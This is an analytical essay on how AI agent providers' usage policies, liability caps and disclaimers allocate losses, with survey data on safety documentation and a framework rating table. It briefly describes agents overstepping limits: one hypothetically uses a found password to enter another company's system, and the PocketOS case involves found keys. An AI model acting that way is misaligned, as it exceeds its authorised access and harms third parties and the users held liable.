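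Suppose a firm's agent meets an obstacle, finds a password and, without being asked, uses it to enter another company's system. Unauthorised access violates the usage policy, and the firm was responsible for preventing violations. If the other company sued Anthropic, Anthropic could ask the firm to pay, with no upper limit.

The firm could plausibly reply that a step nobody requested was not its "use" of the service. It could also reply that the duty does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of the law. The terms do not settle which side is right. Anthropic, in turn, defends its customers only against claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property, which is a real protection but has little to do with what an agent does.

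### How much the user could recover

If a user does have a claim against the provider, the contract limits how much they can recover. The table shows the most that three consumer contracts would allow after a year, assuming a plan that costs $20 a month.

| Provider | Limit in the consumer terms | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fees for the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater | $120 |
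| Google | Fees for twelve months or $200, whichever is greater | $240 |
| SpaceXSI | All fees paid or $100, whichever is greater | $240 |

Sebastian Heyneman paid nearly €4,000 after his agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos. Even the higher of these limits would have covered only a small part of that, and each provider would first rely on its broader disclaimers. SpaceXSI's limit does not apply to wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

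Businesses fare somewhat better. Anthropic limits its liability to a commercial customer to that customer's fees for the previous twelve months. If the five-person architecture company paid €100 a month per person, the limit would be 5 × €100 × 12 = €6,000, or 15% of its €40,000 loss. The company might not recover even that, because the terms also exclude indirect damages, including lost data.

Foreseeability matters a great deal in product safety, but it has little effect on some of these clauses. Anthropic excludes liability to consumers "even if the damages are foreseeable". In Europe, SpaceXSI accepts responsibility to consumers for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when they agreed to the terms, and it drops the clause requiring consumers to cover SpaceXSI's losses. A European could argue that SpaceXSI must have foreseen mistaken purchases, since its terms mention both dealings with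 banks and actions unsuited to the user's purpose. An American with the same loss would have a much weaker case. The difference comes from European consumer law.

### Reliance the terms disclaim

Anthropic tells consumers not to rely on outputs or actions "without independently confirming their accuracy". This is reasonable advice for answers, since the user can check a fact before repeating it. But a user who waits to see whether an agent deleted the right folder can only check after the folder is gone, so the only way to follow the advice strictly for actions is to approve each step beforehand.

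In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers to Claude Code, so they no longer need to check each action. Anthropic's engineers thus encourage these subscribers to stop checking, and have good evidence that the software checks better than they do. But the subscribers are under the consumer terms, which leave them with any loss that results from following this advice.

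The company could answer that "confirming" may mean reviewing the result after the task is finished. That reading works for code in a separate copy of a project, where the user can discard a bad result, but not for sent messages or payments. The terms predate the change of default by ten months, so the mismatch may be an oversight that a new version will correct.

SpaceXSI's terms require even more of the user, who is "solely responsible" for the effects of the service and for ensuring that safeguards, testing and monitoring are in place. A software company could do this, but the same terms also allow users as young as 13 with a parent's permission, and make the parent responsible for all of the child's use. ISO lists children among the people whose behaviour a designer must anticipate, and does not let the designer pass that work to their parents.

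SpaceXSI also excludes from the contract any statements its employees or representatives make to the user. This common clause protects a company against claims that a salesperson made extravagant promises. But if a salesperson tells a recruiter that an agent can rank applicants, that statement may still affect the agent's classification under the AI Act.

### What providers publish and build instead

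Usage policies are only part of what a provider does, so it would be unfair to judge a product by its policy alone. A system card, in which a developer reports how it tested a system and what it found, can describe limits that the policy leaves out. A confirmation step before payment can also prevent a mistake that no policy mentions.

Staufer and colleagues examined how much of this was public. From 95 candidates, they selected 30 agents that could act with little supervision, were available to the public by the end of 2025, and were either widely used or from significant companies. Twelve were chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five worked mainly through a browser, and thirteen were platforms for businesses to build their own agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of which concerned safety. They found nothing for 135 of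 the 240 safety entries (56%).

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results published | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| No guardrails documented | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |

ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use were the four products with their own system cards. For most of the others, any published tests were of the underlying model, and such tests are a poor guide to an agent that also has tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Among business platforms, 66% of safety entries were empty, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

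Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence and did not test the agents themselves. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The figures are also almost a year old. Even so, a business customer needs this kind of information to decide "where human review is appropriate", as Anthropic's commercial terms require, and could not have found it for most agents.

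The controls built into products vary just as much. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, which partly fulfils the role that OpenAI's policy gives to human review. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, acted on its own once it had a request, and users had few ways to intervene. Staufer and colleagues also point out that the same ChatGPT window can be used for anything from answering a question to acting on websites, so users may not realise that a request will have real consequences. A usage policy cannot fix this weakness in the interface.

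Business platforms often supply guardrails but let customers decide whether to use them. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a record changes, can run without approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which customers will use such an agent, and customers cannot inspect the model, so each relies on the other.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first and treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what a person wants. Unlike the usage policy, it addresses how an agent should choose its steps when the user has done nothing wrong. But it is a statement of OpenAI's aims, so if an agent ignores it and deletes a folder, that alone doesn't give the user a claim.

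Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, is more specific in requiring a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, and to accept being shut down. An agent that followed this code would have stopped at the credential mismatch in the PocketOS case if a rule had told it not to use keys it happened to find. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is not evidence of how the company's current agents behave.

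### The providers' case for broad terms

Providers have good reason to write their policies as prohibitions, partly because they cannot predict what people will ask for. A list of approved tasks would be out of date within weeks, and it would leave users unsure whether something harmless but unlisted was allowed. Prohibitions are easier to write and to follow, which may be why OpenAI moved towards them.

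The difficulty of listing every suitable task is a better reason for leaving the list open than for saying nothing about what an agent does well or badly. A provider can still name a few unsuitable tasks, such as changing a live database without a backup. Anthropic describes eleven high-risk areas and six kinds of dangerous physical action in some detail, so the difficulty of drafting cannot fully explain the omission.

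Another reason is that large customers can negotiate. The published commercial terms allow amendments signed by both sides, Anthropic may adapt its restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI can grant exceptions. *Loyal Agents* notes that a company selling an agent built on another provider's model can also promise its own customers more than that provider does. A bank with a legal department will probably get terms that suit it. The five-person architecture company will almost certainly accept the standard terms, and a consumer has no choice.

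The strongest reason for a provider to keep its terms short and spend its effort on the software is that design protects people better than text does. ISO would agree, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that a model that checks commands prevents more harm than any clause telling users to be careful. However, the terms are meant to decide who pays for the harm that design fails to prevent. The better the design, the less it would cost the provider to accept some of that loss.

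A rough calculation shows how much depends on the failure rate. Suppose a consumer gives an agent 100 tasks a month for €20, and the provider promises to pay €200 whenever the agent causes a loss in intended use. If that happens in 1 task out of 10,000, the promise costs:

100 × 1/10,000 × €200 = €2 a month

That is a tenth of the €20 the customer pays. At 1 task in 1,000, it would cost the full €20. These figures are invented, and a provider would also have to deal with false claims. But a provider that has measured its agent's failures could work out what it can afford to promise, and could exclude bank transfers or charge more for them. A provider with a blanket disclaimer doesn't have to work this out.

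### How far each provider meets the framework

The ratings below are based on the providers' policies, terms, system cards and product controls. "Partly" means that the provider addresses only some cases or addresses them outside the contract.

| Part of the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the intended use | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| States limits of competence | Partly: system cards for two agents | Partly: a system card for Claude Code and a list of high-risk areas | Leaves out |
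| Plans for good-faith misuse | Partly: human review, approval at checkout | Partly: qualified review, auto mode, safety advice | Leaves out of the terms |
| Addresses abuse | Meets | Meets | Partly: prohibitions and suspension |
| Prefers design to warnings | Partly: approvals and an isolated virtual computer | Partly: auto mode, and independent limits for hardware | Leaves safeguards to the user |
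| Accepts losses from failures in intended use | Leaves out | Leaves out | Leaves out, with more protection for European consumers |

Google's system card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use partly meets the requirement to state limits, and Google also publishes a list of prohibited uses for generative AI. Its consumer terms place most of the loss on the user. Microsoft's draft code would add a clear rule for agents that meet an obstacle. However, its agent builder, Copilot Studio, lets businesses deploy agents that can start in response to an event, such as a new email, and work with nobody involved. For those agents, much depends on what the customer writes into the workflow.

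OpenAI and Anthropic do more about abuse than machinery law would require, but less about intended use, where a manufacturer's duties are heaviest. This is partly because abuse brings bad publicity and attention from regulators, and a ban is easy to write, while customers could hold a provider to a precise description of an agent's purpose and limits.
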